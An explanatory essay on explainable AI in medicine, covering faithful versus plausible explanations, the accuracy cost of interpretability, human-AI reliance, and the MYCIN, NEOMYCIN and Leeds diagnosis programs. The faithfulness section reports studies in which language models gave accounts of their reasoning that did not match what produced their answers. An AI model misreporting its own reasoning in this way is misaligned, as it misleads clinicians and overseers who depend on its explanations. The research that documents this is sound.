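# Explaining AI systems to domain experts, and what it costs in performance

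## What it means for an expert to check an AI system

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that studies how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users. It matters most where a domain expert, someone trained in the field where the advice applies but not necessarily in AI, has to act on an output and take responsibility for the result. A radiologist is one example. In medicine, software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient is called clinical decision support. Many of these systems are opaque models, whose calculations are too large or too unfamiliar for a person to follow. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether experts need systems that reason as they do, how much that requirement reduces accuracy, and which explanations, if any, lead to better decisions.

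Suppose an emergency physician is treating a man with a fever, a cough and pain when he breathes in. She expects pneumonia, but the hospital's AI system returns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The treatments differ, and she is responsible for whichever one he gets.

To accept the advice, she needs either evidence she can check herself (a swollen calf, a scan) or good reason to think the system is usually right about patients like this one. To reject it, she would like to find the mistake. Perhaps the record lists an operation last month that another patient had. To argue with the system, she also has to be able to delete the operation and see whether the answer changes. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, call this ability to challenge an output "contestability" and want designers to build it in from the start.

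*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts should test an opaque system's predictions against real outcomes instead of asking for accounts of its inner workings. Clinicians seem to want reasons, though. In the interview study *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink." Rethinking is sensible in that case, but a wrong diagnosis can also come with a plausible explanation.

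### Three senses of reasoning like an expert

The idea that the physician could check the system if it reasoned as she does can mean three different things.

- **The same knowledge.** The system draws on facts that she also holds, for example that recent surgery raises the risk of a clot.
- **The same concepts.** The quantities in the calculation are ones she has words for, such as "enlarged right ventricle", and not a pattern of grey values spread over thousands of pixels.
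- **The same order of steps.** The system works through the case as she would, perhaps by listing the candidate diagnoses and ruling out the most dangerous one before the others.

A system can have one of these without the rest. A program could hold a textbook's worth of rules about clots and apply them in an order that no physician would follow. A risk score that adds up points for age, pulse and recent surgery uses a physician's concepts throughout, but she doesn't examine a patient by adding up points. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, makes a similar distinction among three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. The expert lacks the relevant facts only in the last case.

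Of shared concepts, steps and knowledge, shared concepts are probably the most useful for checking, since they let a clinician compare the system's claim with the patient in front of her. Shared steps would let her find where her reasoning diverged from the system's. Shared knowledge doesn't guarantee that she can do either. However, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that human and machine concepts overlap only in part, so what a model computes under a familiar label such as "sentiment" may differ from what people mean by it. Sanchez and Yu want outputs in the field's vocabulary, but not if that excludes findings that contradict what the field believes.

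### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is one whose own calculation a person can read and follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) proposes a practical test, which is whether the user can predict how changing an input will change the output. A physician can do this in her head with a points score.

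A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method or model. LIME, a well-known example, generates many slightly altered copies of the patient's record and runs each through the opaque model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, giving the most influence to the copies that most resemble the original record. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they describe how the model behaves for records similar to this patient's but may not hold for others.

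In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against relying on post hoc explanations of opaque models where the stakes are high, and disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched the opaque model everywhere, nobody would need the opaque model, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while using different inputs. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model that uses race could imitate the first fairly well, but it would explain a prediction by a factor that the original never used.

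Readable models need checking too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. For example, attention weights record how strongly a language model draws on each word of its input. Researchers had treated them as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them.

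Whatever produces it, an explanation usually takes one of six forms. For the man with the suspected clot they might look like this:

- **Rule trace:** the rules that the system applied, such as "recent surgery and sudden breathlessness suggest a clot".
- **Feature weights:** how far each input pushed the answer up or down, for instance surgery strongly up and fever slightly down.
- **Heat map:** a colour overlay on the scan marking the regions that most influenced the output.
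- **Similar past cases:** earlier patients whose records or scans resemble his, with their diagnoses.
- **Counterfactual:** a small change that would flip the answer, such as "pneumonia, if his oxygen level had been normal".
- **Written reasons:** sentences that argue for the diagnosis. When a language model writes out steps before or with its answer, the text is called a chain of thought.

Researchers have studied some kinds of explanation much more than others. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of imaging systems. Thirty-seven used heat maps or other ways of scoring the importance of inputs, 11 used examples and one used rules. But heat maps for different answers can look alike. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps for the same photograph of a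 dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Weld, drawing on psychology, notes that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The physician wants to know why the answer is a clot rather than pneumonia, and a bright patch over the lower right lung does not help her if both diseases would light up the same patch.

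### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on measuring the two separately and add that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. A physician's approval of an explanation is therefore evidence only that it is plausible.

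*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from earlier work, in which researchers traced what happened inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table, for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with a separate calculation. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, which is a valid way to add but leaves out the lookup. Barez and colleagues also examined 35 medical AI papers that used chain of thought and found that 14 relied on it as a true account of the model's reasoning.

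One rough test of faithfulness is to remove a stated reason from the question and ask again. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 medical exam questions, had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer, and then removed those concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. In a question about a newborn, one model cited both a heart defect and the baby's facial abnormalities, but only deleting the heart defect changed its answer. The low figure probably exaggerates how often the models cited concepts they hadn't used, because when two findings each point to the same diagnosis, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged even if the model used both.

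An explanation can faithfully report a model's reasoning even when that reasoning is bad. The physician would want such an explanation because it lets her see the error. A wrong answer is worrying when the explanation that comes with it is convincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a language model's explanation of itself persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

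### Measuring accuracy and what a constraint costs

Many medical studies score a model by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two patients with clots scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two patients without clots 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a patient with a clot and a patient without one. The model orders three of these pairs correctly and one incorrectly (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a high AUC doesn't show that the scores are accurate probabilities.

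To measure how much performance is lost by requiring interpretability or human-like reasoning, researchers train two models for the same task on the same data, one with the constraint and one without, and compare their scores on cases that neither has seen. The constrained model can score higher, as in a comparison Sanchez and Yu describe for random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees. A variant that concentrates on fewer inputs, and keeps only the combinations that recur when the data are resampled, was better than the standard version at predicting a step in how human cells process RNA (0.51 against 0.44 on a measure related to the AUC). However, a standard random forest is a fairly weak baseline, and the result depends heavily on the baseline chosen. Rudin objects to comparisons in which the interpretable model is the weak one, arguing that it would hardly be fair to compare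 a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blame the gap on interpretability.

### The expert and the system together

All of this concerns the system alone, but the physician makes the decision. She can err through overreliance (accepting wrong advice) or underreliance (rejecting right advice). Complementary performance means that she and the system together do better than either does alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn against judging these outcomes by how often people agree with the AI, because someone who accepts everything agrees 100% of the time without ever telling right advice from wrong.

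A hypothetical example illustrates what an explanation has to do. Suppose the AI system's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases. The physician accepts 90% of the right advice, which gives 72 correct diagnoses. She rejects the other 8 pieces of right advice, works up those cases herself and reaches the right diagnosis in 4. She also rejects 10 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice and reaches the right diagnosis in 6 of those cases. In total, she diagnoses 82 of the 100 cases correctly.

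| | Correct when the advice is right (80 cases) | Correct when the advice is wrong (20 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 + 4 = 76 | 6 | 82 |
| Explanation makes her accept everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Explanation makes her reject 80% of wrong advice | 76 | 9.6 | 85.6 |

Each further piece of right advice that she accepts gains half a case on average, and each further piece of wrong advice loses 0.6. Persuading her to accept more advice helps only if she accepts more than 1.2 further pieces of right advice for every wrong one. Here she has 8 right pieces left to accept and 10 wrong ones. An explanation that helps her tell right advice from wrong is not limited in this way. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely do this unless they let the person verify the answer.

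Explanations can appear to help experts check a system's advice when they only persuade them to accept it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and there was no evidence that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. In the imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, but only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect against wrong advice, and two of those found that they did.

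Complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is uncommon. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the combination beat people alone by about half a standard deviation. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell about a third of a standard deviation short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

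In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out when an expert and an AI together outperform each of them alone. If their shared answer stands whenever they agree, the pair does better than both members exactly when two conditions hold. Where the expert overrules the AI, the AI must be wrong more often than right, and where the expert gives way, the expert's first answer must have been wrong more often than right. The researchers found the pair ahead in three of the seven sets of clinical data they examined.

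In one of the seven studies, radiologists reading knee MRI scans were right 76% of the time alone, a simulated AI 80%, and the two together 77%. In another, orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures were right 79% of the time alone, a real AI 78%, and the two together 88%, although on only twelve X-ray images. Both groups kept a right answer against wrong advice about nine times in ten. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the orthopaedists switched in 38 of 47 readings and the radiologists in 46 of 284. The radiologists' counts look more like ordinary underreliance than a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI weakens the expert's habit of correcting it. Campagner and colleagues attribute failures like the knee study's to that trap.

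*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier work in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. Yet 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people. An explanation that stops lay people from accepting too much advice could fail to stop radiologists from ignoring correct advice.

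## MYCIN, the infection adviser that answered questions about its rules

Researchers at Stanford University built the program MYCIN in the 1970s to help physicians treat bloodstream infections and meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The physician typed in answers to questions about the patient, and the program printed a list of the organisms most likely to be responsible and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN was an early expert system, a program that applies knowledge collected from specialists, and it could show how it had reached its advice.

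### Rules and backward chaining

Specialists in infectious disease supplied the knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules. One of the shortest is Rule 009: if the organism is gram-negative (a standard laboratory stain turns it pink, not purple) and its shape is a coccus (round), then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8, where 1 is certainty) that it is *Neisseria*, a genus that includes a common cause of meningitis.

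*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program turned such rules into English. The team wrote the rules in the programming language Lisp from a library of only 60 building blocks, and gave each block an English template. MYCIN could then translate any rule automatically, so the text the physician read came from the same rule the program ran.

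MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the evidence. To identify an organism, it gathered every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked each rule's conditions. Rule 009 depends on the stain result, which no rule could infer, so MYCIN prompted the physician for it. When other rules had conclusions about a condition, that condition became a new goal, and MYCIN repeated the process until each branch ended in something the physician had entered or could not answer.

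MYCIN searched its rules exhaustively. To decide whether a rule that covered only bacterial meningitis applied, it worked through all its rules about the type of meningitis, including the ones for viruses, fungi and tuberculosis.

### Certainty factors

The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor, which is not the same as the probability of *Neisseria*. The specialist writing a rule had to judge how much more strongly to believe the conclusion once the conditions were known to hold. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's review of the project, gives the nearest equivalent in terms of probability, where *h* is the conclusion and *e* the evidence:

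(P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*))

The denominator is the distance from the original belief to certainty, and the factor is the share of that distance the evidence closes. If a physician put the chance of *Neisseria* at 20% before seeing the stain and 84% afterwards, the factor would be 0.64 / 0.80, or 0.8.

This determines how two supporting factors, *x* and *y*, combine. Starting from no belief either way, the first takes the total to *x* and leaves a gap of 1 − *x*. The second closes a fraction *y* of that gap, making the total *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). Factors of 0.8 and 0.5 therefore give 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The order makes no difference, and supporting evidence can never push the total above 1. When a rule's conditions were uncertain, MYCIN reduced the rule's contribution.

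This arithmetic treats each piece of evidence as independent, which it often isn't. A high fever and a high white cell count are both signs of a severe infection, so a program that adds up both partly counts the same thing twice. Weak evidence also accumulates too easily. Ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each come to 0.89, more than Rule 009 gives on its own. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes both problems and also reports that specialists had built the harm of missing a disease into their factors. A high total for *Streptococcus* might partly reflect the danger of leaving it untreated, and a physician who read 0.8 as an 80% chance would have misunderstood it. However, the team found that the exact numbers mattered little. Specialists needed only four or five levels of strength, and the program still worked after small changes to the factors.

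### Asking WHY and HOW

The explanation facility began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's designers, had added a command that printed the rule the program was using. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team realised at a weekly meeting that an English version of the rule would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Randall Davis, another team member, then developed the command into two, WHY and HOW. The team wanted explanations partly because physicians were morally and legally responsible for acting on the program's advice.

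Both commands relied on a record called the history tree, which MYCIN built during the consultation. Each node of the tree was a goal, such as finding the identity of the organism. The node listed any question MYCIN asked the physician and the rules it tried, including which rules succeeded and which condition stopped each of the others. If checking a rule created a new goal, MYCIN added that goal below the current one. To answer WHY, MYCIN moved up the tree from the current question to the goal above it, and to answer HOW, it moved down from a conclusion to the evidence for it.

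In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The physician typed WHY. MYCIN printed that the answer would help determine the category of the organism, followed by Rule 037, with the conditions already established listed separately from the one still open. The established conditions were that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, there would be strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

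When the physician typed WHY again, MYCIN gave the next higher goal, which was to identify the organism. Rule 003 used the category to do this. It made members of the family strong candidates (0.9) if they responded to air in the same way as the organism.

Next the physician went down the tree, using HOW to ask what had established that the organism was facultative. The source was Rule 027, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). When she used HOW a last time, to ask about the gram stain, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question, which would have let a physician who had mistyped the stain result find the mistake.

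MYCIN could also answer questions about conclusions it had not reached. When a user asked why it had ruled out *Streptococcus*, it looked up the rules that could have identified the organism as *Streptococcus*, found only Rule 033, and reported that the rule requires a round organism while this one was a rod.

These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because MYCIN read them off the record of what it had done. A language model's written reasons come with no such guarantee. Scott and colleagues held that an explainable program "need not be a psychological model" of a physician, provided that it uses the same or similar knowledge as an expert to reach the same or similar answers. MYCIN fits that description because it had the specialists' knowledge and many of their concepts, but worked through a case by trying every relevant rule in turn, which no physician does.

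### The blinded evaluation

In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared MYCIN's advice with that of physicians on ten cases of meningitis. For each case they assembled ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received at a county hospital, and the recommendations of a medical student and seven Stanford physicians, five of them faculty members. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions, which came in random order and a standard format so that the specialists could not tell which was MYCIN's.

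MYCIN received an acceptability rating of 65%. The University of St Andrews' *Case Study*, a lecture slide, gives rounded ratings of between about 40% and 60% for the faculty members, 60% for a postdoctoral fellow, 45% for a resident and 30% for the student.

Eight evaluators each judged ten cases, making 80 judgements for each prescriber, so the gap between 65% and 60% is only four judgements. MYCIN was about as good as the best of the Stanford specialists on these cases, and probably not better. The human scores are low partly because experts on meningitis disagreed about treatment. The evaluators didn't know which prescriptions were the computer's, so they couldn't mark them down or up for that reason.

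The evaluators judged only MYCIN's prescriptions and did not see its answers to WHY and HOW, so the result is not evidence that explanations helped anyone catch bad advice. It does show that a program with readable rules could match specialists. But the evaluation did not include an opaque model for comparison, so it cannot show whether readable rules made the program less accurate, or by how much. The team had planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its infectious disease rules in 1978.

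### What physicians said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what a computer consultant should be able to do. Eighty-five had enrolled in a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 had not enrolled, and were the 41% who returned the questionnaire from a sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians. Respondents rated 15 requirements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Seven of the ratings are below, with standard deviations to show how widely the answers varied.

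| The system should... | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| display common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 1.13 |

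Explaining decisions came first. Simulating physicians' thought processes came seventh, and opinion on it was more divided. So these physicians distinguished between a system that explains itself and one that thinks as they do. The rating of −0.45 means that they did not insist on a perfect diagnostic record, though they may still have thought accuracy important.

A survey like this can show what people say they want and roughly in what order. The order seems fairly stable, since 29 non-physicians ranked the requirements nearly the same way. Participants who answered the questionnaire again after the tutorial demanded more overall (the average rose from 0.44 to 0.72), but their order didn't change.

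But respondents could rate every feature highly, and they never had to choose between a system that explained its advice and a more accurate one that didn't. Designers therefore can't use the ratings to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. The ratings also don't show that physicians make better decisions when they have one. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians will reject a system that gives advice dogmatically, even if it is accurate. This goes further than their data, because it predicts behaviour from answers to a questionnaire.

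Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge that they cannot generalise with certainty from a sample with close ties to one medical school, although later in the paper they see no reason to expect markedly different results nationwide.

### The tetracycline rule

The sharpest criticism of MYCIN's explanations came from William Clancey, who had helped build them. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls joining the project in 1975 and puzzling over a short rule about the antibiotic tetracycline. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. This became a practical problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students.

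Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives one of MYCIN's rules as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The reason is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. The specialists had left this reason out of MYCIN, so no command could display it. Typing WHY would display the rule and the goal it served, and typing WHY again would display the next rule up.

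The omission matters when someone has to decide whether to follow the advice. A physician who knows that the danger is stained teeth can prescribe the drug anyway when the infection might kill the child. With only the rule, she could not tell whether the harm from breaking it would be cosmetic or fatal. In practice most physicians would know about tetracycline, and a trace of rules may be enough for a reader who only needs reminding, but it is much less useful to a student or a specialist in another field. The omission also makes the system harder to maintain. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify.

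A second gap concerned the order of the questions. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order the team had entered them in. In one consultation it asked in succession about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism and whether the patient had caught meningitis in hospital. No line of thought connected these questions, though a physician watching would look for one.

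Sometimes the order of a rule's conditions had a purpose, which the person who wrote the rule knew but the program did not record. For example, one rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, which stops MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks.

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds, illustrated by a rule that links steroid treatment in a patient with bacterial meningitis to *E. coli* and two other organisms.

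- **Support** is the reason the rule holds. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.
- **Structure** is the way the rule fits in with others. Steroid treatment is one of several conditions that make a patient a "compromised host", and such patients tend to get infections from unusual organisms.
- **Strategy** is the reason for considering the rule at this point. A physician looks for a compromised host when she wants to be sure that her list of possible causes is wide enough.

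Clancey considered fixing this by writing the causal steps into the rules, so that MYCIN would reason from steroids to weakened immunity to infection. He thought this would often fail because many of the steps, such as a bacterium traveling from the throat to the brain, cannot be observed. Physicians usually go straight from a finding to a likely diagnosis and use the causal explanation later to check that everything fits. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they followed every day, they often answered slowly and tentatively, and sometimes they had no answer. The reasons for the rules were not steps in these physicians' reasoning, so a program could copy that reasoning perfectly without containing the reasons.

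### NEOMYCIN

*NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) describes a new version of MYCIN that followed a physician's order of steps, based on psychological research and records of experts working through cases. MYCIN had relied on its user to suspect meningitis, but NEOMYCIN was meant to start earlier, with a complaint such as headache and fever, and to consider causes other than infection.

The main change in NEOMYCIN was to separate medical facts from diagnostic strategy. The facts included a hierarchy of diseases, causal links, and trigger rules that made the program consider a diagnosis as soon as a telling symptom appeared. The strategy consisted of general rules that mentioned no particular disease. For example, if two candidate diagnoses differed in some feature, such as how far the disease had spread, one rule made the program ask a question to distinguish them. NEOMYCIN kept a changing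 list of candidates, which physicians call the differential, and used the strategy rules to decide what to ask next.

Clancey and Letsinger describe the case of Mike, a four-year-old with double vision. From that symptom NEOMYCIN inferred meningitis with a certainty of 0.7, then asked how long Mike had had neurological signs. The answer, 13 days, favoured chronic over acute meningitis. Double vision also suggested raised pressure in the brain, and therefore a mass such as an abscess. When the user added that Mike had a headache, the program asked whether he had a stiff neck. He did, which added a second factor of 0.7 for meningitis and brought the combined certainty to 0.91.

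After a question about fever, the differential contained both a brain abscess and chronic meningitis. An abscess affects one spot, so NEOMYCIN asked whether Mike had signs of localised damage. He didn't. Later, to check for leukaemia, it first asked the broader question of whether Mike was a compromised host, as an expert would to save time.

Because the strategy was now explicit, NEOMYCIN could explain it. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) compares MYCIN's and NEOMYCIN's responses to WHY. When MYCIN asked whether a patient lived in a crowded environment, it explained the question with a rule connecting crowding to one kind of bacterium. It could not explain why it had established meningitis before asking whether the meningitis was bacterial. When NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient had recently been in hospital, it explained that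 it was completing the diagnostic information with a general review of the patient's medical history. A physician can disagree with a plan like that, for example because the case is too urgent for general questions.

It is hard to judge whether the new order of steps reduced accuracy. Clancey and Letsinger report only that preliminary runs gave results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions. The version in Mike's case had just one or two rules for most diagnoses, and the paper contains no blinded comparison like MYCIN's. Clancey and Letsinger also list things they did not yet understand about physicians, including how urgency, cost and human values enter into a diagnosis. The rebuilding also took many hours of work with the experts who wrote the original rules to establish what the rules were for.

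In the early 1980s, Clancey thought of the justification for a rule as objective documentation of why it was correct. By 1993 he called it a design rationale, a record of why people wrote the rule as they did and what was wrong with the previous version. He argues that one can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. For example, the story about stained teeth explains why the tetracycline rule exists, but it doesn't prove that the rule is right for a particular child.

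His 1983 paper already gave an example of a satisfying but false justification. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria "eat" glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research had discredited the explanation, but the sign remained useful.

Clancey writes that if he had seen things this way in 1975, he would have taken MYCIN into the medical school before building GUIDON. He would have shown students the cases it handled well, then challenged them to find patients in the clinic it could not handle and to explain why.

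## Probability programs against programs that imitate physicians

NEOMYCIN followed a physician's order of steps, but a program built at the University of Leeds a decade earlier did not try to. F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues built it to help surgeons with acute abdominal pain, which is common and hard to diagnose. It used a table of how often each symptom and sign occurs in each of seven conditions, including appendicitis, inflammation of the gallbladder and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no apparent cause. For each new patient, the program applied Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, and printed how likely each condition was.

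### Bayes' theorem and the independence assumption

Suppose that 30% of patients who arrive with this kind of pain have appendicitis, so the prior probability is 0.3. The doctor notes a finding that is present in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, 300 have appendicitis, and 180 of those have the finding. So do 70 of the remaining 700. That makes 250 patients with the finding, of whom 180 have appendicitis, and the probability rises to 180/250, or 0.72. In symbols, where *A* is appendicitis and *f* the finding:

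P(*A* given *f*) = P(*f* given *A*) × P(*A*) / [P(*f* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*f* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)]

A second finding is easier to handle with odds. After the first finding, the odds of appendicitis are 180 to 70. If the second finding is twice as common in appendicitis as in the other conditions, the odds double to 360 to 70, which is a probability of about 0.84.

Doubling the odds is only correct if the two findings are independent once the disease is known. Among patients with appendicitis, and separately among those without it, having the first finding must not change the chance of having the second. Real symptoms often break this condition. If the second finding were another sign of the same tenderness and always accompanied the first, it would add no information, and the right answer would still be 0.72.

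### The Leeds trial and the eight-hospital study

De Dombal's team tested the program in 1971 on 304 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds. They entered the findings that the registrar, a mid-ranking hospital doctor, had recorded on first seeing the patient, and kept the program's answer from the clinical team so that it couldn't affect treatment. The condition the program rated most probable matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases. The registrars were right in 77.0% of cases, and the most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6%. The senior clinicians had the advantage of often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program's failures include eight patients whose conditions were missing from its table and two whose findings the doctors couldn't agree on.

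The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior clinicians recognised 75. The program wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, compared with 27 for the clinicians. Such mistakes can lead to an unnecessary operation.

The trial ended in August 1972 after covering 552 patients, and the surgeons had improved as well. The share of appendices that perforated before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during the trial, then rose back towards its old level. Taking part evidently helped the doctors, but the program's probability calculations may not have been the reason.

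Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tried to separate the possible causes. Their study covered eight British hospitals, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the system was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the perforation rate fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

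In four of the hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups that received different parts of the package. The forms listed the findings to record, and the feedback showed doctors how accurate their own diagnoses had been.

| What the doctors had | Correct initial diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Neither forms nor computer (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 68% or more |

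Forms alone account for 11 points, about half of the total gain. Adding the computer brought another 8, and adding feedback at least 3. The split would probably differ if the parts had been added in another order, but forms and computers also contributed about equally in a regression analysis. A form prompts a tired junior doctor to look for every sign on it, which is useful even without the computer. Some of the improvement across the eight hospitals came from doctors giving a diagnosis more often. The researchers counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and such cases fell from 14% to 2%.

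The program did much worse than it had in Leeds. It was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases for which the researchers could check its answer, or just over 70% if they added the obvious cases that doctors hadn't entered. Adams and colleagues point out that the original study used registrars and theirs used more junior doctors. A program that reasons only from recorded findings will do worse if the person recording them misses some, however good its probability table is.

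Most doctors liked the system, though 30% of those who answered a survey said it took too long when they were busy. Good results did not guarantee that hospitals would keep it. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced a system of this kind in 1987, but only two were still using it routinely after a year, according to *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993), a study of what went wrong there.

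### The argument for imitating experts

By the time of the eight-hospital study, most researchers in medical AI had given up on probability. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) recounts the objections. Critics said that programs like the Leeds one covered unrealistically small areas of medicine and that errors from the independence assumption would become unacceptable in larger ones. One group had shown that a program of this type became less accurate as its designers added more findings.

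According to *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987), most observers had concluded that a program with expert ability "must in some fashion mimic the behavior of experts", so researchers then began to study how experienced clinicians solve problems. MYCIN's rules were one result. Schwartz and colleagues thought that rules captured only the surface of what experts do, and that a field as broad as internal medicine was too complex to describe with rules.

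A second line of work assumed that a good diagnostician matches the patient against remembered profiles of diseases. Its best-known program was INTERNIST-1, which covered all of general internal medicine. Its successor, QMR, covered more than 600 diseases and about 4,000 findings. Each profile listed how often a finding occurs in the disease and how strongly it should make a physician suspect that disease, both as numbers. A third number represented the finding's general importance, so that a high fever counted for more than a sore back. The program combined the three numbers into a score for each disease and ranked the diseases. It could also compare a group of competing diseases while setting others aside, which allowed it to find two illnesses in one patient.

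Schwartz and colleagues call the performance of such programs often impressive but list serious weaknesses. A fixed profile can't represent a disease that looks different in its third week than in its first, or one that a second illness or an earlier treatment has altered. They add that programs based on simple matching could not explain how they reached their conclusions.

Studies suggested that experts relied heavily on cause and effect in difficult cases, so researchers built programs that did too. A causal program stored the states of the body as nodes and connected them with links from cause to effect. For each patient, it looked for a small set of hypotheses that could explain the findings, then worked forward from each one to predict what else should be true. If a patient was passing little urine, for instance, the cause might be kidney damage or a shortage of fluid. These lead to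 different amounts of sodium in the urine, so the program would request a urine sodium test.

Causal links also allowed a program to detect when a proposed cause was too small to account for the severity of a finding. Suppose a patient is anaemic and has lost some blood, but not enough to produce anaemia that severe. A program that only matched findings to profiles would accept the bleeding as the cause, but a causal program would look for another source of bleeding and, if it found none, consider a laboratory error.

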